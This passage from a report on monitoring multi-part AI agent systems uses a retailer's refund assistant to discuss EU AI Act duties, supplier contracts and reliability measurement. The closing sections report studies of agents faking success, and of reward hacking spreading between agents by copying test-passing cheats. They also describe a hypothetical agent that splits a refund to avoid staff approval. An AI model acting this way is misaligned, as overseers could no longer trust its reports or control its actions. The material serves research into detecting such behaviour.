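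A tool chosen at run time could therefore count, although the Commission had not said so by June 2026. Applying the rule would be awkward, because under the Act the assessment should come before the use. The agent could find the service, use it to score forty applicants and stop using it before anyone asked whether it counted. It is also unclear who made the modification when no person chose the tool. CERRE sees a similar difficulty in Article 25(1)(c), under which a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The article is written for cases where someone decides on the purpose, but an agent may gradually take on a high-risk purpose that nobody chose.

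### Can an organisation fix the scope in advance?

Agents select tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified at deployment. A Stanford Law School article published in March 2026 argues that the Berkeley profile acknowledges that this changes a system's scope, but still relies on controls that assume the scope is fixed.

The article similarly criticizes human checkpoints that occur after a set number of tool calls, because the review may come too late. The refund assistant makes three tool calls in a simple case, so a checkpoint after every 50 calls would let about sixteen refunds through before anyone reviewed them.

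The usual reply is that an organisation can limit the system to a fixed set of actions. The retailer would keep a list of approved tools, pin versions where suppliers allow it, and have its orchestration code check every action against the assistant's permissions. If the tracking company adds a claims tool, the code leaves it out of the list given to the model and blocks any attempt by the model to call it.

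Stanford Law School similarly recommends lists of allowed actions and a dry run that compares the agent's planned actions with those the organisation has approved. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Someone still has to decide in advance what the agent may do, but software then applies that decision to each action, so the organisation does not have to trust the agent to stay within its description.

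McCann gives a theoretical reason for checking individual actions. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour will obey a given rule. But it's easy to decide whether a single request, such as "refund £40 to the original card", meets a written condition.

Even with a closed list of tools, a system can combine them in many ways. Four tools allow 1,024 different sequences of five calls, and eight allow 32,768, without counting differences in inputs. A check that looks at one action at a time may approve every step of a harmful sequence. Pinning versions also has limits, as Together AI's redirection showed, and a live service such as parcel tracking may have no version to pin. The retailer would therefore still need its tests for silent changes.

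These restrictions also make the assistant less useful. Suppose a new courier handles the parcels in 4% of the retailer's refund cases, and the assistant can't look up those parcels until staff approve another tool. Staff would have to decide 400 claims a month, which would take 40 hours at six minutes each. If the model is pinned, the retailer doesn't get the lab's improvements until it has tested the new version. Without extra sub-agents, the assistant may have to work through a large order one parcel at a time.

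This trade-off is reasonable for refunds, because the job is narrow and a wrong payment costs money. A research assistant would lose much more, since its main value may lie in finding sources that nobody thought to list. The retailer can reduce its own work by matching the review to the tool. A tracking service that returns one of five fixed statuses might need a day's testing, while anything that can move money should go through the full assessment.

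### Reassessment triggers for the refund assistant

The retailer can add a list of triggers to its scope statement so that staff don't have to argue over each change. It also needs a way to handle false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about 18 times a year even if the model never changed. If the retailer repeats the test after each alarm and acts only when the second test also goes off, it should expect to act on about one false alarm a year, provided the errors are independent.

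The thresholds and intervals below are examples that the retailer would adjust to its own risk tolerance.

| Trigger | How the retailer notices | What it reassesses | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab releases a new model version or retires the pinned one | Release notes | The whole assistant, on the full set of refund cases | The old version stays in use for as long as the lab offers it |
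| Two model-change tests in a row raise an alarm | Daily test of 15 short requests | The whole assistant, on the full set of refund cases | Staff approve every refund above £25 |
| An MCP tool's name, description or inputs change | Comparison with the approved text at each connection | The tool's permissions and its effect on the model's choices | The code blocks the tool |
| More than one of 50 known parcels has a wrong status | Weekly lookup | The tracking dependency and the 24-hour age limit | Staff decide claims that rely on tracking |
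| The model requests a tool that isn't on the list | Refusal by the orchestration code | Whether the tool belongs inside the boundary, and whether to approve it | The code keeps refusing |
| A second sub-agent starts | Record of each sub-agent's start and end | Permissions, and the messages between agents | The code stops the sub-agent and passes the case to staff |
| A refund limit or permission grows | Nightly comparison with the scope statement | Risk tolerance and human oversight | The old setting returns |
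| Decisions differ with and without memory | Monthly run of the same cases both ways | What the assistant may store, and for how long | The assistant runs without memory |
| A manager wants to use the assistant's records to rate refund staff | Approval form for new uses | Whether the system becomes high-risk under the EU AI Act | The new use doesn't start |

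## Who must monitor which part

Almost every trigger on the retailer's list works only if the retailer notices the change, even though the lab knows when it replaces a model and the tracking company may know when a courier's data stops arriving. The kind of obligation those companies are under determines whether they have to monitor their own parts or tell the retailer what they find.

A legal duty comes from legislation, and a regulator can penalise a company that ignores it. A voluntary commitment, such as adopting NIST's risk framework, lasts only as long as the company keeps it up. Only the companies that signed a contract can normally enforce its terms. If the tracking company promises to report outages within an hour and doesn't, the retailer may have a claim against it, but a customer still waiting for £40 usually won't.

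A voluntary standard can become a contractual obligation, as when a buyer makes ISO/IEC 42001 certification a condition of a contract. The law can also require a contract, as the EU AI Act does in some cases.

### When a company becomes the provider

The Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. The refund assistant probably isn't one, and it is outside the Act for now because it serves only UK customers. To make the duties easier to follow, suppose the retailer uses the tool for ranking job applicants from CERRE's example to hire staff for a new branch in Dublin. A software vendor built the tool and sells it under its own name, so the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The tool calls an AI lab's model and a third company's service, which scores candidates' answers in video interviews.

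The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text in force since 27 July 2026, sets out three ways in which another company becomes the provider:

- Name: it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- Modification: it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- Purpose: it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

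The first rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. If the retailer put its logo on the hiring tool, it could therefore agree with the vendor that the vendor would keep monitoring the tool. The other two rules have no such wording. A retailer that turned a general chatbot into a hiring tool could pay someone else to do the monitoring, but it would still answer to the regulator as the provider.

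When another company takes over as provider, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help its successor. The 2026 amendments specify that this help, under Article 25(2), includes adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The failure modes may matter most for monitoring, because the vendor might already know that the tool misreads two-column CVs, which the retailer could take months to discover.

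The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Providers of multi-purpose systems, such as language-model APIs and agent platforms, have a second reason to exclude high-risk uses. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the high-risk duties apply to them under the Commission's draft guidance unless they exclude such uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. A retailer that ignores the exclusion and ranks applicants with a general chatbot takes on all of a provider's duties and has no right to the original provider's help.

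### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The vendor would need one agreement with the lab and another with the video-scoring company. The 2026 version added the words "AI model", which makes it harder for a lab to argue that the paragraph doesn't cover it.

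The two companies decide what the agreement contains, within the limits of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The vendor could reasonably ask the video-scoring company for error rates by accent, a test account and notice before any change of model. It would have a weaker case for demanding a kind of access that no supplier in the industry provides. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, free of charge.

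The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, also added breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to the list of offences that can lead to a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. But the new entry refers to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A company that supplies only an ordinary software tool doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups. If that supplier and the vendor that needs its information never sign an agreement, the regulator may be able to fine only the vendor.

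Article 25(4) also doesn't apply to tools, services, processes or components that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. A vendor that connects a free MCP server from a code-sharing site therefore has no right to an agreement with whoever wrote it. Nor does Article 25(4) give deployers a right to an agreement with the vendor's suppliers, so if the retailer suspects that the video scores are wrong, it has to ask the vendor rather than the video-scoring company.

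### The deployer's monitoring and the provider's

Article 26(5) sets out the retailer's own monitoring duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer monitors a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, passes information to the provider. The deployer must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

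The provider writes the instructions, so it largely determines what the deployer has to check. Suppose the vendor tells the retailer to compare each month's shortlist with the full set of applicants by age and sex, but leaves the video-scoring service out of the instructions. The retailer can then follow them exactly and never look at a video score. NIST's Measure 2.4 has a similar weakness, since it covers only the components an organisation has already mapped.

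A deployer must also act on problems it notices itself. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the ordinary monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

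The provider's duty is broader. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must have a post-market monitoring system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime and judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's high-risk requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and the risks, and the provider must base it on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

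Article 72(2) requires the vendor to gather data, which "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but gives it no right to the retailer's records. Only the retailer knows which candidates its managers rejected after an interview, or which hires left within a month. Article 26(5) requires the retailer to inform the vendor only "where relevant", so the vendor would be wise to specify in the sales contract exactly which data the retailer must report and when.

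The same paragraph requires the provider to analyse the system's interaction with other AI systems, where relevant. This is the closest the Act's monitoring rules come to addressing compound systems. If the video-scoring service uses AI, the vendor should check how its scores affect the ranking, for instance whether one low score pushes a well-qualified candidate to the bottom. A postcode database isn't an AI system, so this requirement doesn't cover it, but the general duty to monitor performance would still cover any effect it has on the tool's accuracy.

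The harder case is a system the vendor doesn't know about. The retailer might connect an agent that reads the ranking and books interviews in that order until the week is full. A small difference between the tenth and eleventh candidates would then decide who gets an interview. The vendor can't analyse that interaction unless the retailer tells it about the agent, and the retailer may not realise it matters.

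Who supervises the monitoring depends partly on who made the model. Under the 2026 regulation, only the AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include law enforcement and regulated products. If the lab sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise the lab, while a national authority would supervise the retailer as deployer. A national authority would normally supervise the vendor too, because the vendor uses another company's model.

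### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The start dates that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 are now law. The amending regulation, dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, on what model providers must document | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 72, on the provider's monitoring | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Articles 25 and 26, for systems in listed areas such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
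| Articles 25 and 26, for systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 72 applies earlier because legislators postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to systems connected with certain regulated products.

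The duty probably has little practical effect yet. The provider is supposed to check for continued compliance with requirements that don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start at the same time. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Article 72 therefore doesn't seem to cover a hiring tool on sale in December 2026 until its vendor significantly changes its design.

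This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid describing later changes as redesigns. One unit sold in time is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. For a tool that calls a hosted model, that protection depends largely on whether a new hosted model counts as a significant change in design, which the regulation doesn't settle.

The Commission is still issuing guidance. In its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it planned to publish guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, the duties of providers and deployers, and substantial modification. It also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. Legislators removed its power to impose a binding template so that providers could adapt their plans to their own organisations.

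### What the lab must tell the companies that use its model

Article 53 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. If the retailer offered the refund assistant to its Irish customers, the retailer would become the provider of an AI system in the EU, and the lab would owe it information about the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that intend to build on their models. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act. The lab may still protect its trade secrets.

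*Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the lab's documentation, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. Where this applies, the lab also has to describe how the model interacts with outside hardware and software.

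Nearly all of this describes the model as the lab released it. Annex XII has no entry for the model's performance in live use, hosting faults, recent incidents or the date of the next update. A lab that replaced a model would have to revise the documentation, but Article 53 doesn't set a notice period. The retailer could therefore still need its daily test to find out that the model had changed overnight.

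Providers of free, open-source models with public weights don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The retailer could inspect the weights of such a model, and if it ran the model on its own servers, nobody else could replace the model. If it used the model through a hosting company, that company could replace it, as Together AI did when it redirected customers' requests.

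### Voluntary frameworks

Most of the monitoring advice relevant to the refund assistant is voluntary while it serves only UK customers. In NIST's risk framework, Govern 6 covers policies for third-party software, data and other supply-chain issues, including contingency plans for failures in third-party data or AI systems that an organisation considers high-risk. Under Manage 3, the organisation regularly monitors the risks and benefits of third-party resources, documents its controls, and includes pre-trained models in its routine system monitoring. A retailer following this framework would therefore monitor the hosted model and parcel tracking as well as its own code.

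Under the three controls in Annex A.10 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation allocates responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. It also sets up a process to make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, and it takes its customers' needs into account. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies this in writing. An auditor can check that the retailer has allocated the monitoring of parcel tracking to someone, but that allocation binds the tracking company only if the company agrees to it.

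Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. One of its four themes is making humans meaningfully accountable, which includes dividing responsibilities clearly both within an organisation and with outside companies.

For third-party parts, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking that each part comes from a trusted source and is up to date, then entering it in a trusted registry. They also recommend limiting agents to approved tools, in approved versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. One reason is "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close or identical to that of a real one. If the retailer's registry records the tracking server's exact address and owner, a developer is less likely to connect the assistant to an impostor.

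The agencies recommend a registry of agents, separate from the registry of parts. Each agent gets its own cryptographic identity and an authorised role, and the system refuses access to any agent that isn't listed. The organisation periodically compares the list with the agents actually running. The email writer would be in the registry of agents, and parcel tracking in the registry of parts.

The agencies also refer buyers to US guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. The retailer could use the list to check whether the tracking company uses a code library with a known security flaw. The list wouldn't show whether a courier's data were a day late, because that is a fault in the service rather than in its software components.

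The guidance's advice on third-party parts is mainly for developers and vendors, and its advice on continuous monitoring is mainly for vendors and operators. The retailer both develops and operates the refund assistant, so both sets of advice apply to it. As the operator of the hiring tool, the retailer would have to rely on the vendor's registry and should ask to see that registry before buying.

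The agencies recommend that operators monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. But they warn that tools "may operate outside of the system's monitoring boundary", which makes the tools' actions difficult to account for. For parcel tracking, the retailer can do this monitoring only until the request leaves its own servers. It can validate the reply, as the agencies also recommend, but it can't monitor how the tracking company produced it.

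### US federal agencies

Memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) bind federal agencies but not the companies that sell to them. Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires an agency to monitor its "high-impact" AI for poor performance and adverse effects once it is in use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says this single category covers uses that need extra care because they could affect people's rights or safety. An agency can waive some of the requirements, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies must now disclose these waivers publicly.

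The EU and the US can classify the same hiring tool differently. Recruitment is one of the EU's high-risk areas. In the US, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (August 2026) reported that the federal government's personnel agency thought AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably didn't belong in the category needing more risk management. An agency that followed this advice could use the tool without M-25-21's monitoring duty.

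Agencies pass some duties on to vendors through contracts. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with its principles in new contracts for language models and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate those principles. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must also supply model and system cards, acceptable use policies, user guides and a way for users to give feedback.

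The OMB memorandum is a legal instruction to agencies, and it reaches suppliers through contract terms. It shows that a large buyer can obtain documents that a single retailer might not. But the compulsory reports concern bias, so an agency would have to ask separately for reports of outdated data from a connected tool. The memorandum was issued in December 2025 and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

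### AI labs' terms for third-party connectors

AI labs have generally left customers to choose connectors and bear the risk. In its 2025 documentation for connecting Claude to remote MCP servers, Anthropic described the servers as third-party services that it didn't own, operate or endorse. It told developers to connect only to servers they trusted, after reviewing each one's security practices and terms. In documentation from the same year, OpenAI warned that data sent to an MCP server was subject to that server's own storage policies.

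Under terms like these, the retailer can't assume that the lab is checking the tracking server. The lab would also have difficulty doing so, because the retailer's orchestration code connects to the server. The lab's model receives only the result, such as "lost in transit", and the lab has no record of where the parcel actually was.

### A responsibility table for the refund assistant

The table below shows who must monitor each component. The retailer's duties come from its own decision to follow NIST's framework, since no AI law currently requires it to monitor the assistant. The other companies' duties come from their contracts, and the payments company's also come from financial regulation.

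| Component | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who must monitor it | What the retailer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt and orchestration code | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | Nothing |
| Safety filter | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | Nothing |
| Order search | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer | Nothing |
| Email writer | Retailer sees the instructions and emails; lab sees the model | Retailer and lab | Retailer | Warning of a model change |
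| Hosted model | Lab sees the weights and servers; retailer sees inputs and outputs | Lab; retailer picks the version and settings | Retailer, for refund decisions; lab, for its service | **Unannounced changes and hosting faults** |
| Payments API | Payments company; retailer sees confirmations | Payments company; retailer sets permissions | Retailer, for wrong refunds; payments company, for its service | **Whether an unconfirmed refund went through** |
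| Parcel tracking | Tracking company and couriers; retailer sees the status | Tracking company and couriers | Retailer | **The age and source of a status** |

The bold cells mark the three places where the retailer most needs information that another company holds. The payments gap is the easiest to close, because the retailer only needs a way to look up a refund by its unique reference, and the payments company doesn't have to reveal anything about how its network works.

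The retailer's daily test partly closes the gap for the hosted model, but without the lab's help the retailer couldn't tell a deliberate update from a faulty server.

Parcel tracking is the worst of the three because even the tracking company may lack the information. If a driver scans a parcel at the depot but forgets to scan it at the door, the courier's record is wrong and the tracking company unknowingly passes on the error. A typical service contract wouldn't help either. If the tracking company promises that its server will be available 99.5% of the time, it could return day-old statuses all month and still keep that promise, because the server answered every request.

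If the refund assistant were high-risk and used in the EU, the retailer would be both its provider and its deployer. It would have to monitor the whole system under Article 72, and Article 25(4) would require written agreements with the lab, the payments company and the tracking company. The fourth column would hardly change, but the retailer would have a legal argument for filling in the fifth.

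### Should suppliers have more of the duty?

One practical reason to place more duty on suppliers is that it reduces duplicated work. If 1,000 retailers each look up fifty known parcels a week, at a minute per parcel, they spend more than 800 hours a week searching for the same faults. The tracking company could find many of them with one alarm that goes off when a courier's data stop arriving. It is also the only company that can repair its service, so when a retailer finds a fault, other customers benefit little until the tracking company acts on it.

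Bargaining power also affects whether customers learn about model changes. A large bank might persuade an AI lab to give notice of every change, but a medium-sized retailer will probably have to accept the lab's standard terms. Asking about a suspected change may not work either, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found when they asked providers. A legal duty to disclose changes would give small customers information that they can't get by negotiating.

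The main argument against making suppliers monitor for harm is that they can't see it. The tracking company knows that it reported a kettle as lost, but not that the kettle arrived and the retailer refunded it anyway. To monitor for wrong refunds, it would need refund records from all its customers, which would put a large amount of personal data in one more place. It also can't anticipate every use. One customer might use the same status to decide refunds and another to decide drivers' bonuses, and the acceptable error rate would differ.

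Heavier duties might also lead suppliers to withdraw. Article 25(2) already lets the seller of a general-purpose system avoid helping later providers by ruling out high-risk uses, and the Commission's draft guidance encourages such exclusions. If suppliers had to monitor every customer's use, more of them would probably forbid difficult uses. Some customers would go ahead anyway, with even less information than before. Volunteers who publish free tools might stop, which is a good reason for the open-source exception, even though the exception leaves the vendor without an agreement.

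Shared duties can also make everyone less careful. If the law required both the retailer and the tracking company to check statuses, each might cut its own checks, assuming the other was doing them. Sun and colleagues ask for an identifiable party responsible for each obligation for much the same reason.

These objections count against making suppliers monitor outcomes, but much less against making them report what they already know. The tracking company can put a time on each status and warn its customers that a courier's data have stopped without any refund records. The more sensible division is for suppliers to disclose changes and known faults, and for the company using the part to measure the results. The 2026 wording of Article 25(2) requires the disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, but only when one company takes over another's role as provider.

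The retailer can write the same division into its contract with the tracking company:

- Every status carries the time of the courier's last scan.
- The tracking company gives 14 days' notice before it changes a tool's description, inputs or rules for marking a parcel as lost.
- It sends an alert within an hour if a courier's data stop arriving.
- The retailer may run its weekly test lookups and, in return, reports any wrong statuses it finds.

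A small retailer may not have the leverage to get all four. In that case the time stamp is the one to insist on, because the retailer's 24-hour age limit depends on it. If the AI Office publishes its model terms, the retailer could also use their wording, even though the refund assistant isn't high-risk.

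## Measuring a system made of many parts

The retailer now knows which parts it has to watch and what it can ask its suppliers to report. It still has to choose what to measure, how many refund cases to check and how large a change should worry it. Official guidance leaves most of these choices to the organisation.

### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the difficulties that practitioners meet when they monitor AI in real use. NIST published their work in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops from spring 2025, which 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium attended. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

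- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended. For the refund assistant, this means whether it still decides claims correctly.
- Operational: whether the infrastructure gives consistent service, for example how often parcel tracking fails to reply.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, such as whether customers understand the emails.
- Security: where the system is open to attack or misuse.
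- Compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and policies.
- Large-scale impacts: wide downstream effects, such as one group of customers losing valid claims more often than others.

One fault can fall into several categories. An outdated parcel status, for example, is an operational problem for the courier and a functionality problem for the retailer.

Many of the difficulties are basic. Workshop participants asked how to set a performance baseline and how far results may depart from it before someone acts. They lacked ground truth, meaning reliably correct answers to compare outputs with. They also struggled to detect drift, a change over time in inputs, components or behaviour that makes earlier test results a poor guide. The cost of computing power and trained staff made these problems harder, and may lead some organisations to avoid thorough monitoring. The retailer would lack ground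 truth from the start, because a customer who gets £40 back for a kettle that later turns up has little reason to report it.

Rao and colleagues document these problems but do not prescribe a method or settle who should monitor and how often. One participant asked whether continuous monitoring has to be continuous. The paper's evidence consists of workshop notes and excerpts from papers, so it is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but not to how common each problem is.

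The same problems make it hard to monitor a system and its components under Measure 2.4 of NIST's risk framework. *Measure*, a chapter of the framework's Playbook, suggests comparing production results with those from before deployment, setting control limits (bounds on normal variation) and checking outputs against new ground truth as it becomes available. If results differ, the organisation should consider whether an error is spreading from one part to another. The chapter gives no sample sizes or thresholds. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation also documents the risks it can't measure, so the retailer should record that it doesn't know how many of the refunded kettles arrived.

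### Component and end-to-end measures

A component measure judges one part by its own job. An end-to-end measure judges what happened to the whole claim. Measure 2.4 calls for both, and each component measure for the refund assistant has an obvious blind spot:

| Part | Component measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Share of legitimate messages it blocks | A blocked customer gives up and never becomes a refund case |
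| Model | Share of test claims it decides correctly | A sound decision based on an outdated status |
| Order search | Share of searches that find the right order | The model reads the wrong line of the order |
| Payments API | Share of requests that it confirms | A lost confirmation leads to a second payment |
| Parcel tracking | Share of known parcels with the right status | The status changes between the lookup and the refund |
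| Email writer | Share of emails that match the note | The note has the wrong amount |

An end-to-end measure would catch most failures in a refund system. A reviewer checks whether the customer received the right amount, once, or a justified refusal, and whether the email was accurate. But a falling end-to-end success rate doesn't identify the part at fault, and the drop appears late. Testing the courier lookup on fifty parcels whose status is already known can reveal a data failure before any customer complains. An end-to-end measure can also miss two errors that cancel out, as when the courier wrongly reports a parcel "lost in transit" and the model misreads the report and refuses a refund that wasn't due.

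The definition of success matters as much as the choice of measure. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on jobs completed through simulated APIs, with up to 20 dependent subtasks each. To pass, an agent had to leave the simulated system in the right state and return the right answer. On the longest jobs, 219 runs failed, excluding groups of tasks that included ones no model could pass. In 169 of those runs (77%), the agent left the system in the right state and failed only on the answer. Nearly all of the 169 came from two of the simulated settings, so 77% isn't a general rate. A retailer that checked only its payment records would miss this kind of failure, such as when an agent issues the correct refund but sends the customer an incorrect email about it.

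In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs and classified 6,967 mistakes. Even in some runs that counted as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted a system or faked its success. The retailer's reviewers should therefore check for unwanted side effects as well as whether the refund was correct.

### How the reliability of the parts combines

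Suppose that each of the assistant's six main parts works correctly in 98% of claims, that every claim uses each part once, and that one failure anywhere spoils the claim. If the failures are independent, so that a failure in one part makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

About 89% of claims succeed, so about 1,140 of the 10,000 claims each month go wrong in some way. Many of these failures wouldn't cause wrong refunds, because a failed search may only send the claim to staff. But if every failure did cause one, the retailer would need each part to fail in no more than one claim in 3,000 to stay within its tolerance of 20 wrong refunds a month.

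Real failures often share a cause. The lab's model both decides the claim and writes the email, so one fault at the lab can spoil both steps of the same claim. When each of the six parts fails on 2% of claims, 98% of claims succeed if all six parts fail on the same ones. If no two parts ever fail on the same claim, the failures add up to 12% and 88% of claims succeed. The true success rate must lie between these two figures, and multiplying the parts' success rates gives an answer near the bottom of that range.

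Wan and colleagues found that agents completed 74% of jobs made up of 20 subtasks, although multiplying the pass rates for single subtasks predicted only 41%. Part of the gap came from the grading, which didn't recheck every earlier subtask. The researchers attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that does well early in a job tends to do well later too.

The failure rates don't always stay fixed, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes when their earlier ones remain in the text they are working from. In its experiments, prompting models to check their own work didn't fully remove the effect, and majority voting helped little. But according to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Where it occurs, a part that passes 98% of isolated tests may do worse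 in the assembled system, and overall success can fall below 88%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that reliability falls faster than tasks grow longer, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. That explanation holds only if one error raises the chance of the next, as when the model puts the wrong amount in its note and the email writer repeats it. If errors merely cluster in the same claims, more of the other claims have no errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how errors build up over long runs as an open research question, so the retailer should treat 89% as a planning figure and measure the actual figure.

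If the code retries each failed step once, and the two attempts fail independently, a part's failure rate drops from 2% to 0.04% and overall success rises to about 99.8%. But the code can retry only the failures it detects, and a second request to the tracking company may return the same outdated status. Retrying a payment request may also pay the customer twice.

Retries can also hide an unreliable part. Wan and colleagues gave 19 models five attempts at each task. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once ranged only from 85% to 92%, but the share it passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The retailer should therefore record separately how often first attempts succeed.

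A check can catch failures that retries don't. Suppose it sends staff 90% of the 1,140 failing claims and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. About 114 failures get through, and staff spend 147 hours reviewing about 1,470 claims at six minutes each. The 90% figure is optimistic if the check relies on the same information as the part it checks, because a second model that reads the same false parcel status will probably approve the same refund.

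A warning doesn't help if nothing acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, and a language model annotated them, so the study doesn't show how often warnings prevent failure.

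Wang, Wen and colleagues also searched the full text of a larger collection, which included 58 failed runs of one hand-built system. In 26 of those runs, a model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone counting final answers would have recorded these failed runs as completed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

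An agent's failure rate can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments, fixing each design and analysis in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail, and instructions not to write code to fit the tests. Agents could respond honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by stopping to report the problem, or they could cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the test's expected answer.

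In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which gave these results:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| Only honest work in the team record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
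| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| No cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 2% |
| At least one cheating neighbour, in the same kind of network | 44% |

Vaid found that a sentence in the teams' instructions, rather than teamwork, explained the rise from 7% to 33%. According to that sentence, the system would accept any program that passed the tests the agents could see. Of 68 lone agents given the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without it.

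Seeing an accepted cheat had a much stronger effect, and catching the cheat only partly undid that effect. The AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked well when the cheat had no label, and 20% of agents cheated afterwards. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after the same warning.

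For the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Three rounds after the first cheat, cheating had risen to 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% where they posted warnings.

These figures don't predict how often refund agents would cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. But the main comparison used the same model with the same rule against cheating, and its cheating rate went from 7% to 94%, so a test of that model alone would have given the retailer a very poor forecast.

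The refund assistant has only one sub-agent and no shared team record, but the risk would grow if the retailer ran several refund agents with a common memory. One agent might split a £180 refund into two payments of £90 to avoid staff approval, and the memory might record the claim as successfully closed. If the retailer tested each agent with an empty memory, it wouldn't see other agents copy the trick. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations, and marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

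### How many cases to review

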